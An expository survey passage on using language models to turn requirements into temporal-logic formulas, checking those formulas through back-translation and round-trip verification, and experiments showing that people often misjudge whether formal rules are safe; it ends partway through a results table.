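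Single models that compared the request directly with the formula agreed with the experts in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases. Back-translation did better, but its result came from a panel of three models and from different cases. Ye and Yin acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole gap to translating the formula into English.

Experts also examined 634 formulas that the automated loop had accepted, and judged 629 (99.2%) correct. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the experts compared each formula's full meaning with the intended requirement. However, two of the five successful repairs that the appendix describes in detail end in a formula that is wrong as printed.

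One is a request for a car's hazard lights to start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the switch or the car places an emergency call. In the seventh round the judge accepted

(switch → F[0,0.5] flash) ∧ (call → F[0,0.5] flash)

The formula has no G in front, so it covers only a press or a call at the start of the run. Brunello and colleagues made the same mistake with their lift.

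The other is a request for a drone to reach an altitude band within 40 seconds and stay there for the following five minutes. The model's first formula was F[0,40](band ∧ G[0,300] band), which means that at some moment within 40 seconds the drone is in the band and remains there for 300 seconds. That is what the request asks for, but the simulated user rejected it. In the eighth round the judge accepted

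¬band U[0,40] (band ∧ G[0,300] band)

Like the rule about the closed and open door, this formula is impossible to satisfy under Ye and Yin's definition of "until". Under the more common definitions, it forbids a drone from overshooting the band and settling into it a few seconds later. These two formulas may be among the five that the experts rejected, or Ye and Yin may have shortened them for publication. Either way, an accepted English version did not guarantee a usable rule.

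Ye and Yin also tested what happens when the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the bad formulas it receives. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of requests that ended in acceptance rose to 92.0%, while true accuracy fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. A formula that stays wrong for ten rounds is judged ten times, so the probability that it is accepted at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An overseer who catches 90% of wrong formulas would therefore eventually approve most of those the model can't fix. Strong models are affected much less because they present fewer wrong formulas.

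### What the real users did

The participants in the smaller test wrote the 40 requests, and each request went through all seven models, for a total of 280 sessions. The participants read the English versions and wrote their own corrections. They accepted a formula in 202 sessions (72.1%), with 154 of 160 sessions ending in acceptance for the four strong models and 48 of 120 for the three weak ones.

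These results show that people can use the loop without reading any logic, and that with a strong model they usually finish quickly. They don't show how often the accepted formulas were right, because Ye and Yin report no expert check of them. A user who misreads the English may accept a wrong formula, and this still counts towards the acceptance rate. Ye and Yin note that acceptance does not prove the formula matches the user's intent.

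The participants also only had to recognise their own requests, whereas the overseers in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment had to foresee every behaviour a set of rules allowed.

Even a careful user cannot see some differences between intent and behaviour, because the English repeats the names of the atomic propositions. For "a blue ball", an example from Ye and Yin, somebody still has to decide which sensor readings count as blue and as a ball, and the loop has no step for the user to approve that decision.

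### Explanations by the model that wrote the formula

A model can also explain its formula while it still has access to the request. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and ran each combination five times, producing 450 formulas. The models wrote one or two paragraphs with each formula on why it matched the requirement, linking English phrases to parts of the logic.

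The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, and the worst model 63% of the time. Newcomb and Ochoa found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas, but thought they might not be enough for developers without training in logic. They recommend adding ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. They didn't test the explanations or the drawings on readers.

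Unlike a back-translation, an explanation of this kind is meant to justify the formula, and the same model that misread the requirement writes it. Ye and Yin's back-translator can't produce such a justification because it never receives the request.

Even an independent back-translation might not have exposed the worst mistake in the study. One requirement permits manual override except under two special conditions. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula of the form

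G((automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → X override_permitted)

The formula translates into English as "Whenever automatic selection is on and neither special condition holds, manual override is permitted at the next step." Although this sounds very much like the requirement, the formula does not restrict anything while one of the conditions holds, so it also allows the override in exactly the situations that the requirement excludes. Across all six models, only 17% of the formulas for this requirement were right. The wrong ones often had the "if … then" reversed.

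Omissions may be easier to notice. Under another requirement, the person who started a call can talk and everyone else can only listen. The models' formulas were right 27% of the time and often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. A user who read a faithful translation of an incomplete formula might well ask about the people it left out.

In Bayat and colleagues' software for designing controllers, fixed rules translate the formula into English, and a language model adds an explanation to help the user interpret the translation. The user approves or rejects only the translation, not the explanation.

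Their own data support this caution. To create test sentences, they had three language models rephrase rule-based translations without changing the meaning. They reviewed the paraphrases from which none of the tested models could recover the formula, and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases. The random formulas made the task unusually hard, but the models had started from English that already followed the formula piece by piece.

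Saha and colleagues check translations without relying on the user's reading. Their program collects formulas from several language models, finds traces that some formulas allow and others forbid, and has models judge those traces against the original text. The generating models then revise their formulas. For 89 of 106 sections of the driving law, the result met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. The method needs the formulas to differ, so if every model reverses the override requirement in the same way, the program finds no trace to check.

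## The view that people cannot check a system by reading its rules

Ye and Yin's loop, like any method that ends with an English sentence, depends on the reader noticing when the sentence allows something it shouldn't. Some researchers doubt that people can do this reliably, even when the translation is faithful. Their evidence comes from experiments that asked readers questions with definite right answers, rather than how well they felt they understood.

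### Trained readers of Z

The earliest of these experiments used Z, a mathematical notation for describing a program's data and operations. Z has no operators for time, but it shares "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" with temporal logic. Psychologists already knew that people make systematic mistakes with these words in ordinary language. In *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) set out to test whether people make the same mistakes with symbols. *Reasoning about formal software specifications* describes an initial study in which many people did.

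In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (1998), the same three researchers describe a pilot task in which every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. They then ran four larger experiments with 120 people, mostly university staff, who had used Z for four and a half years on average. Nearly all had studied formal logic.

One of the study's questions concerns a nuclear reactor. The rule is that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the status report is not "Ok". Participants are told that the report is not "Ok" after a check, and are asked what they can conclude about the temperature. The right answer is "nothing", because the rule leaves open other causes of a bad report. Concluding that the temperature was too high treats "if" as "only if". On some questions of this form, up to 45% of participants made this mistake. When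 they only had to apply a rule directly, such as working out the report when the temperature is too high, 98% of the answers were right.

In this experiment, people who saw realistic examples such as the reactor were right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw rules about colours and shapes. But familiar content does not always help, since the group with abstract material did better on many tasks in the other experiments. A reader who knows something about reactors can use that knowledge instead of the rule, which works only when the two agree. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, concludes that a specification's content, its use of negation and the reader's experience all influence how people reason about it.

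Vinter and colleagues also used their results to predict errors. In one example, a missile system follows the rule "if the missile is not at the target, the report is 'miss'", and the report is "hit". The reader has to work backwards to conclude that the missile is at the target. The model predicts that an expert will reach this conclusion 95.6% of the time. Rewording the rule as "if the report is 'hit', the missile is at the target", which means the same, raises the predicted figure to 99.5%. For a novice, the same coefficients give a rise from about 79% to 97%. The model explains only 18% of the variation in people's answers, so these percentages are rough, but they give some support to the idea that an engineer can make a rule easier to read without changing its meaning.

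Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, are more optimistic. They tested 25 students who had spent about two months on a course in Z. The students were right 89% of the time on questions about mathematical symbols, 79% on "if … then" and 63% on operations with an incomplete description. Among the "if … then" questions, only those with one "if … then" nested inside another gave them much trouble, with 66% right compared with 83% for a single one. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that modest training is enough for people to understand specifications, and that Vinter and colleagues' findings "do not necessarily hold".

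The two sets of figures are fairly similar, and the disagreement is largely about whether four right answers out of five is good. Siu and colleagues point out that the students were taking a course on this subject and did best where they only had to recognise symbols.

The 63% is the most relevant figure for an overseer. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read Z as if it were a program, in which a variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it. In Z, a variable that the description doesn't mention may take any value afterwards. Rules in temporal logic likewise allow whatever they don't forbid. An overseer with a programmer's habits might assume that a door stays shut because no rule mentions opening it.

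### Where LTL misleads people who know it

The study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody in the audience noticed, although some of them knew the language. The researchers then spent two years finding out what people get wrong about LTL.

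They collected likely misunderstandings from 90 students on a logic course, who wrote questions for one another. They then tested a selection of questions on 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers, mainly in formal methods or AI, who had used LTL before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
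|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

So all three groups found reading easier than writing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants people to read rules written by a program. But Greenman and colleagues warn that the English answers can hide a misunderstanding. Somebody who translates "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" has replaced the symbol "U" with the word "until". The answer is correct, but its writer may still misunderstand what "until" requires.

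For this reason they also showed people a formula and a single trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. Together, the three tasks revealed several persistent misreadings. The runs in the last column show why each misreading matters.

| Formula | What some people took it to mean | A run that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|
| p U q | q need never happen, as long as p continues | p holds for ever and q never does: the formula is false |
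| p U q | p has to stop when q starts | p is still true when q starts: the formula can be true |
| p → XXX p | Whenever p holds, it holds again three steps later | p holds only at steps 1 and 4: the formula is true |
| F(p ∧ X G ¬p) | p holds at exactly one step | p holds only at steps 1 and 3: the formula is true |

Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud, and two of the researchers, showed the first misreading when they translated formulas into English. The third misreading comes from a missing G. Like Brunello and colleagues' formula for the lift, the formula in the table applies only to the start of the run, but people read it as if it included "always". People often gave the fourth formula, wrongly, when asked for one that means a light is on in exactly one state. It means that the light is on at some point for the last time. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a robotics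 paper and in talks by roboticists.

Like Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students, some students also assumed that anything not mentioned in a formula stays the same. This happened with both the lights on a panel and the engine, door and headlight of a locomotive, so the assumption probably didn't come from one particular example.

Replacing the symbols with English words also caused a problem. The students in the second round used software that writes the operator X as "after", so "after Red" means "Red is on at the next step". Several students wrote "Red after (not Red)", joining two events as in English. The software accepted this but interpreted it as a different formula. Greenman and colleagues changed the word to "next_state" in later courses, and their data suggest that this helped. A back-translator that swaps each operator for an ordinary word could cause the same problem, because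 readers interpret the word by its everyday meaning.

All three groups of students came from one course at one university, and they worked on formulas without the software that would normally help them. Greenman and colleagues add that software would not catch every such mistake. If an engineer misunderstands a formula and builds the same misunderstanding into the system, the system and the formula agree, so the software finds no counterexample.

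### Judging one situation at a time

People can do very well at applying a rule written in English to a single situation. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, asked 25 people 60 such questions about a car on a motorway, sorting emergency patients, and a hand game. For example, the rule might be that a simulated driver merges left when there is a vehicle in front of it and none to its left. Participants saw the rule as an indented list, looked at a picture of the traffic, and decided whether the driver would merge.

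They were right 92.6% of the time and took about half a minute per question. They couldn't rely on common sense alone, because some of the simulated agents behaved badly, such as a driver that merged left when there was a vehicle on its left.

Booth and colleagues mainly wanted to know which logical form is easiest to read. Their experiment found no significant advantage for the form many researchers assume is easiest, a list of alternatives each made up of simple conditions, as in "A and B, or C and D". Longer formulas took more time and lowered people's confidence, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell when a "not" applied to a whole group of conditions, as in "none of the following". Of the 25 participants, 23 named "none of" as particularly hard.

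The explanations contained no temporal operators, and the researchers had already dropped two logical forms because they produced formulas so long that people in the pilot studies wouldn't read them. The experiment therefore tested readers under favourable conditions. It shows that ordinary readers can apply short English rules accurately, so the results of the next experiment are harder to explain by readers not understanding "and", "or" and "not".

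### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked people to judge a rule by everything it allows. They recruited 62 adults, some through MIT's pool of public volunteers and others by writing to formal methods research groups. Participants learned the rules of a simple grid version of capture the flag, received instructions on reading STL, and answered practice questions with feedback.

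Each participant then judged 30 of 60 possible cases. Each case gave a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any of the red players, who never moved. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could follow them, or that some plan could follow them and still lose.

The rules appeared in one of three formats. The first was the raw formula. For the second, the researchers replaced the symbols with English words, put each proposition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree, a branching diagram that many AI researchers consider easy to read. The rules had between 17 and 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that they amounted to no more than a paragraph of text. Participants had a reason to try, since they earned 67 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed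 $5, and the top scorers received a further $25.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking at random among the three answers would get about 10 right. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would get about 15 right, slightly more than the average participant did.

The score overstates the danger in one way. It counts an answer as wrong if the participant rejected a bad set of rules for the wrong reason, such as by choosing "no plan can follow the rules" when some plan could follow them and lose. A real overseer who made that mistake would still have stopped the robot.

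Scores also varied widely around the average. If everyone had been equally good at the task, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a test of 30 questions. The actual standard deviation was more than twice that, so some participants must have been much better than others. Familiarity with formal methods accounts for part of the difference, but its correlation with the score was only 0.28.

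### No advantage for the English version

Siu and colleagues found no detectable difference in participants' accuracy between the formula, the text and the tree. Participants slightly preferred the text, and several wrote that it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out.

With about 1,860 answers in total, a large advantage for one format would probably have shown up, though a small one could have been missed. Readers of the text version did no better, even though they had no symbols to decode. This is a serious problem for the view that the symbols are the main obstacle.

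However, the text in Siu and colleagues' experiment was only a formula in words, laid out like computer code. Participants did not read sentences like those that Dwyer and colleagues' patterns provide, or sentences that a language model had written and polished. Kasenberg and colleagues' participants reported that fluent answers were much easier to understand than literal ones. Siu and colleagues did not test whether fluent English would also improve people's judgement of a rule.

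It is also unclear how much a rule's length matters. Neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting had a significant effect, although errors became slightly more common as both increased. Siu and colleagues suspect that other difficulties hid the effect. All of their rules were short compared with those for real robots.

### The bias towards "valid"

Participants tended to approve the rules whether or not they should have. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss, by 1.12 standard deviations. The second result would not show much by itself, because two of the three answers to every question were wrong, but the difference between the two results reveals the bias.

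Approving a bad set of rules is a worse mistake for an overseer than rejecting a sound one, because the robot can then act on the bad rules. A mistaken rejection wastes time.

Siu and colleagues offer several explanations. Psychologists have found that people take longer to process negative information than positive information, and that they tend to prefer leaving things as they are. Participants may also have stopped as soon as they found one plan that won. Suppose the rules require the blue player to reach the flag within ten steps and be home within twenty, but don't mention the red player in the middle of the grid. A participant could easily picture a winning route round the edge and stop there, without noticing that the rules are invalid because they also allow a route through the middle.

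To see whether the bias appears elsewhere, Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on formulas and single traces. People gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every comparison but one. The exception was in one of the three rounds, for traces that violated the formula. This is only weak evidence of the same bias, because people were fairly accurate overall and judged just one trace at a time. Vinter had earlier found similar biases among readers of Z.

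### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

After each case, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right, too small a difference for a manager to use the ratings to decide which judgements to check again.

Thirteen of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods. Siu and colleagues based this on participants' self-ratings, but lowered the rating of anyone whose written explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as thinking that everyday arithmetic was formal logic. The familiar group scored somewhat better than the rest. They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

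The experiment tested only thirteen experts, too few to establish how overconfident experts are in general. But their confidence had no detectable relationship to whether they were right, which matters for organisations that would turn to specialists after poor results from the public.

Confidence was more informative in Booth and colleagues' experiment, where people tended to be less confident and slower on the questions they got wrong. This may be because someone applying a rule to one traffic scene knows when they have gone through all the conditions, whereas someone who has looked for a losing plan and not found one can't tell whether they have looked hard enough.

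### Practice with example runs

If people approve a rule after picturing one good run, making them work through several runs before they answer might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Siu was also on the team, which worked at the same laboratory.

The 55 participants played a simpler game. A blue piece wins if it reaches a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red piece, and the red pieces don't move. Each participant judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid. The rules were longer than in the earlier experiment, with 43 to 97 symbols.

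Hurley and colleagues left out a translation into natural language because Vinter and colleagues' work suggested that ordinary sentences encourage people to reason by everyday habit instead of logic. They wrote the operators as words such as ALWAYS, EVENTUALLY and NOT instead of symbols, and time limits as "from time A to time B". The format was therefore closer to the text in the 2023 experiment than to its formulas.

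The participants were divided into three groups. The control group read the rules and answered. The second group first had to draw example runs on the grid. They needed three winning runs that obeyed the rules before they could answer "valid", or one losing run that obeyed them before they could answer "invalid". The third group did the same, but software rejected any run that broke the rules.

| Condition | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
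|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing. The extra work roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

These figures exclude four people who thought aloud while taking part and eight whom the researchers judged to have given up, for instance because they spent less than a minute per question. That leaves only 13 to 15 people in each group. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect of drawing runs with feedback, compared with reading alone, could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse to 16 points better, so the experiment rules out a dramatic improvement but could have missed a useful one.

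The test was also a poor way to measure who is good at the task. With ten questions and an average score of 65%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is what the researchers observed. That may be why education, scientific background and familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect on accuracy. Only seven participants rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3 out of 5.

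The runs that people drew reveal more than the scores. Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. Some missed a deadline by one step, while others ignored whole parts of the rules. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 attempts, but participants gave up on only eight of 160 questions. Most people could therefore produce runs that obeyed the rules when told about their mistakes.

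This skill did not carry over to judging the rules. Participants who answered correctly were more likely than the others to have drawn runs that obeyed the rules when the rules were valid, but less likely when the rules were invalid. Those who wrongly answered "valid" had found three legal winning runs and concluded that the rules were safe. Some who correctly answered "invalid" were right by accident, because they had based their answer on a losing run that the rules forbade.

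Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing runs may focus people's attention on a small part of what the rules allow. Their procedure may have encouraged this, since they accepted three winning runs as enough work for a "valid" answer.

The 2024 experiment did not reproduce the bias towards "valid", since whether the rules were valid had no significant effect on accuracy. This may be because the sample was smaller, or because the bias depends on having two different reasons for "invalid" to choose between. The problem with confidence did reappear, as confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. People with more scientific and technical experience were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

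### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

Overall, participants in the second experiment were right 65% of the time, compared with 45% in the first. This difference does not mean that people had become better at the task or that the new format had helped.

The main reason is that the later experiment offered two answers instead of three, so a random guess was right half the time rather than a third of the time. Rejecting bad rules for the wrong reason also counted as an error in the first experiment but could not in the second. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly, they would have known it in about 18% of cases in the first experiment and 30% in the second, which removes a good part of the gap. This comparison is only an illustration, because people in the first experiment clearly did not guess evenly.

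The remaining gap has no clear meaning either, because the two experiments used different games, rules and participants, and only the second left out people who had given up. Both figures are far too low for checking a system. Hurley and colleagues write that accuracy between 60% and 70% would be unacceptable in most practical uses of automation.

### What the experiments leave open

The researchers acknowledge that both games are toy examples. They needed a goal as simple as "win" so that every question had a right answer, although in practice a program could check a rule against such a goal. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't validate a rule against a simple goal, they will probably do worse with a complicated one.

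That argument is plausible, but an overseer in a hospital, unlike someone playing a new game, knows the building, the patients and how previous robots have gone wrong. Hurley and colleagues say that people who know the domain would have been more useful participants. Vinter and colleagues' results on realistic content suggest that such knowledge could either help or mislead.

The basic terms used in the 2024 experiment also made the task harder. Every rule referred to fixed positions on the grid, such as ranges of X and Y. The researchers avoided terms like "distance from the goal" and "distance from the hostile piece" because a rule that always kept the blue piece away from the red ones would have made the answer obvious. That was sensible for a test, but an engineer who wants overseers to understand a rule can use the distance terms. The results therefore apply most directly to rules written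 in raw coordinates. Learning programs often produce such rules, like the rule about z that Siu and colleagues quote from the literature.

Most participants were novices, and each had only one session to learn the task. Siu and colleagues defend testing novices because most people who use robots will not have studied formal methods, so a method that needs experts does not produce rules that are "human-interpretable" as promised. They also found only a small advantage for the experts they did test, though they concede that experts might do better with different training. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter found that years of using Z predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training people had received, which supports the idea that experience takes time to build up. Hurley and colleagues agree that one session may be too short. Many of the studies in which this style of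 teaching works well lasted a semester or more.

The incentives also differed from real life. Participants earned money for right answers but lost nothing for approving rules that would have lost the game. Siu and colleagues note that people generally react more strongly to losses than to gains, so an overseer who would be blamed for an accident might be more suspicious. But that overseer might also have learned that nearly all the rules they see are fine, which could make them less suspicious. Neither experiment can show which effect would be stronger.

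Perhaps the most important objection is that the task is very demanding, because the reader has to consider every plan that a set of rules allows. Hurley and colleagues accept this. Siu and colleagues reply that the task is still closer to practical use than matching rules with individual runs, because an operator is more likely to read through a robot's rules and decide whether they suit the job. Any claim that readable rules will make systems safe depends on people being able to read them in this way.

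More recent work suggests that untrained people can do more with temporal logic when the task is easier. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic asked about an agent's behaviour through an interface called ASQ-IT, which expressed their questions in a form of LTL for runs that end. Most participants chose suitable questions and understood the results, although some struggled with constraints and many found the instructions hard at first. They asked about behaviour that interested them and did not have to decide whether a set of rules was safe. Because the tasks differed, the study doesn't contradict Siu and colleagues' result, but it does weaken any general claim that people don't understand temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) still describe evaluation by non-experts as a central challenge, even when a language model has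 written the formula correctly.

Siu and colleagues recommend that researchers stop claiming broadly that formal rules are inherently interpretable, and provide evidence for more specific claims. Siu told MIT News that the results are no reason to abandon formal specifications as a way of explaining systems to people, but that researchers need to think much more about how the rules are presented and how people work with them.

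## Whether the English says what the formula says

Siu and colleagues' readers saw a formula with its symbols spelled out. More natural English can introduce errors in the translation itself, because a sentence may allow traces that the formula forbids or forbid traces that it allows. Ordinary English also has its own conventions for describing time, although Brunello and colleagues consider translation into English the easy direction. The correction loop that Ye and Yin propose depends on this translation being precise, but researchers disagree about how to detect a bad one.

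### Ordinary wording and small traces

Suppose *wait U open* is translated as "The robot waits until the door opens". The formula still holds if the door opens at step 3 and the robot is waiting at step 50, but most people, like some of Greenman and colleagues' participants, would expect the waiting to stop at step 3. To require that, an engineer has to write (wait ∧ ¬open) U (open ∧ ¬wait). To translate the original formula exactly, a translator has to add "and may go on waiting afterwards".

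In conversation, the word "until" also covers two different operators. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) gives every LTL operator a fixed English keyword, using "until" for U and "weakly until" for W. The only difference is that W allows the second event never to happen, provided the first condition then lasts forever. Few people outside logic would know what "weakly until" adds.

"The door is always locked or guarded" has three possible readings. In the table below, each run repeats its last step for ever.

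| Run | G(locked ∨ guarded) | (G locked) ∨ (G guarded) | (G locked) ∨ guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked, guarded, locked | true | false | false |
| guarded, neither | false | false | true |

The second run leaves the door open to anyone from step 2 on, but it satisfies the third formula because a guard was there at the start. If the sentence had "and" instead of "or", the first two readings would be equivalent, so tests with mostly "and" sentences would miss part of the problem.

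Quansah and Bonnah's rules, as printed, turn both the first and the third formula into "always, locked or guarded", so no program could tell from those words alone which formula was meant. But Quansah and Bonnah report that when all 15 million formulas in their data were translated into keywords and back, every result was equivalent to the original according to Spot, a program that compares LTL formulas. Their software presumably uses brackets, since its repair step fixes unbalanced ones. A parser can use these to recover the formula, but ordinary English sentences don't have them.

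Nested time windows cause more trouble. Somebody might translate a robot's rule G[0,10] F[0,5] scan as "For the next ten seconds, the robot scans within five seconds." A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that one scan at second 3 is enough.

| Scans at seconds | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | false | At second 4, there is no scan in the following five seconds |
| 5, 10 | true | At every moment up to second 10, a scan is at most five seconds away |
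| 4, 10 | false | At second 4.5, the window closes at 9.5, before the next scan |
| 4, 9, 14 | true | The scan at 14 is within five seconds of second 10 |

An exact sentence would be "The robot scans within five seconds, and then at least every five seconds until it has scanned at second 10 or later." It is hardly longer than the loose one, but a translator can't produce it by replacing one operator at a time.

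A language model made a related mistake in one of the worked examples in *SCP-NL2TL*. The request was for two objects to overlap for ten time units without a break, starting between times 12 and 17. The translator wrote F[12,17] G[20,30] overlap. The inner window is relative to a moment in the outer one, so this formula requires an overlap that starts between 32 and 37. The automatic judge rightly rejected the formula, but the back-translation was also inaccurate. It reads "at all times between 20 and 30", without "from then", so a reader would take it to mean times 20 to 30 on the clock.

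### Rules that never apply

"Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot halts" translates G(alarm → halt). A run in which the alarm never sounds satisfies the formula, whatever the robot does. A strict reader would accept the sentence for that run too, so the translation is faithful. But a listener will probably assume that the alarm works. If an engineer forgot to connect the proposition "alarm" to the siren, every run satisfies the rule, including one in which the siren sounds and the robot keeps moving. Logicians call this vacuity, meaning that the rule holds only because its condition is never true.

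Tests on the formula alone don't show whether it matches the English. Quansah and Bonnah's software runs the two satisfiability tests that Rozier recommends. The alarm rule passes both, since a trace with an alarm and no halt would violate it. In their experiments, 86% of the generated formulas passed both tests, but only 28% of translations were equivalent to the reference formula.

A program needs facts about the system to detect a vacuous rule, meaning one that never applies. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, give a solver the "if" part of a rule and some background facts (such as that flow rates are never negative), and ask whether they can all be true at once. If they can't, the rule is vacuous. All 39 conditional rules for a dialysis machine passed this test.

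A further test, which also took the other rules into account, flagged two of the machine's 64 rules because their conditions can never arise if the machine obeys the rest. One requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below its lower limit. But the machine must also keep that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so if it obeys, the alarm rule never applies. The other requires the machine to switch to bypass mode when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves its permitted range, although the machine must always keep the conductivity within a fixed range. Someone who reads faithful translations of the rules one at a time could rely on an alarm that the rules together never require. Hall and Eiers treat such a finding as a reason for an engineer to check the rules again, because the rule that excludes the condition may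 be too strong or may exclude it on purpose.

### Translating there and back

One way to check a translation is to reverse it. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model turns a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula into English without seeing the original rule.
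3. A third call turns that English into a second formula.
4. A solver searches for a case that one formula allows and the other forbids.

If the solver proves that no case satisfies one formula but not the other, the formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues use a logic that treats time as a number instead of using temporal operators, but the comparison works for LTL too. Quansah and Bonnah's software uses Spot to check whether any trace satisfies one formula but not the other.

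Amrollahi and colleagues tried the method on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from the state's wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repairs, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. The system then located the step that had lost the meaning and redid it, up to three times. This raised the figures to between 79% and 86%, or up to 95% when Claude located the errors in GPT-5.2's work.

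If all three translations are faithful, they must produce equivalent formulas, so a disagreement proves that at least one step went wrong, though the first formula may still be right. One of the paper's authors, who has formal-methods training, judged 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 11 whose round trip had failed, 8 were faithful to the rule and 3 had one detail wrong. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful. The sample is too small for precise rates, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms.

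Some failures do come from the English. Every repair method failed on the same twenty-six rules, and Amrollahi and colleagues found that exceptions were a recurring cause. The back-translation restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next step reversed its meaning. For a robot, "halt at the line unless a guard waves you on" might become "if a guard waves you on, proceed", which no longer requires the robot to halt.

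Agreement between the two formulas is not sufficient because both can contain the same mistake. If the first translation drops a condition, the English omits it, and so does the second formula. In one of Hall and Eiers's dialysis rules, the blood pump "stops and remains stopped", but their logic describes only the current state of the machine, so it cannot express "remains". All 64 of their rules nevertheless passed the round trip.

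In that case the English may describe the formula accurately, and the fault is in the formula. It is worse for an overseer if the translating model can recover the formula from a sentence that people misread. A model that writes "at all times between 20 and 30" for a nested window might also translate those words back into the same nested window. The solver would then report a perfect match, even though people would take the phrase to mean a different ten seconds.

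A round trip also follows only one interpretation of the original wording. In a separate experiment, Hall and Eiers had a model formalise each dialysis rule five times and found that, for 12 of the 64 rules, the five formulas were not all equivalent. For example, two rules set different air-detection thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the formulas differed in how they treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.

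### Comparing the wording only

A simpler check skips the second formula and measures how similar the back-translation is to the original text. This is a weaker test because one word can change the meaning of a temporal rule. For example, "the blind is closed at some moment in the next 300 seconds" and "the blind is closed at every moment in the next 300 seconds" are almost identical in wording but have different meanings. Two sentences can also mean the same thing but share few words.

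Liu and Srivastva (*VeriTrans*, 2026) used a similarity score based on shared words to check translations of 2,100 logic puzzles without temporal operators. Among translations that scored at least 90%, 98.3% were equivalent to the reference formula. Among those that scored below 70%, 54.1% were also equivalent, so a low score was a poor reason to reject a formula. Raising the pass mark from 60 to 95 left the accuracy of the final answers near 94% and mainly reduced the number of translations that passed. Liu and Srivastva state that their procedure does not test whether the text and the formula mean the same thing.

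Hall and Eiers found the same gap between wording and meaning in 144 rules for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. After one round of repairs, every formula kept its meaning in the round-trip translation, but similarity between the original and reconstructed texts averaged only 0.87, mostly because the model had paraphrased the rules about standards and compliance.

### A description written without the request

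Amster and Baker's tool claimcheck uses two language models to compare a formal artifact with the request behind it. One model describes the artifact in English without seeing the request, and the other compares this description with the request without seeing the artifact. Amster and Baker argue that seeing the request would bias the description, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to interpret the specification as being about sorting.

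One example is a contract, a statement of what a piece of program code guarantees. The code should remove the first element of an array, but the contract has a wrong index and describes removing the last one. The first model, which isn't given the programmer's request, describes the result as "all elements except the last one". The second model then detects the conflict with the request.

Amster and Baker tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and an artifact. The artifacts were contracts in the programming language Dafny and mathematical statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They created the faulty pairs by altering one side. They also rewrote 1,029 artifacts without changing the meaning, so that a judge could not do well just by spotting edited artifacts. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful artifacts that the judge accepts and the percentage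 of faulty ones that it rejects.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
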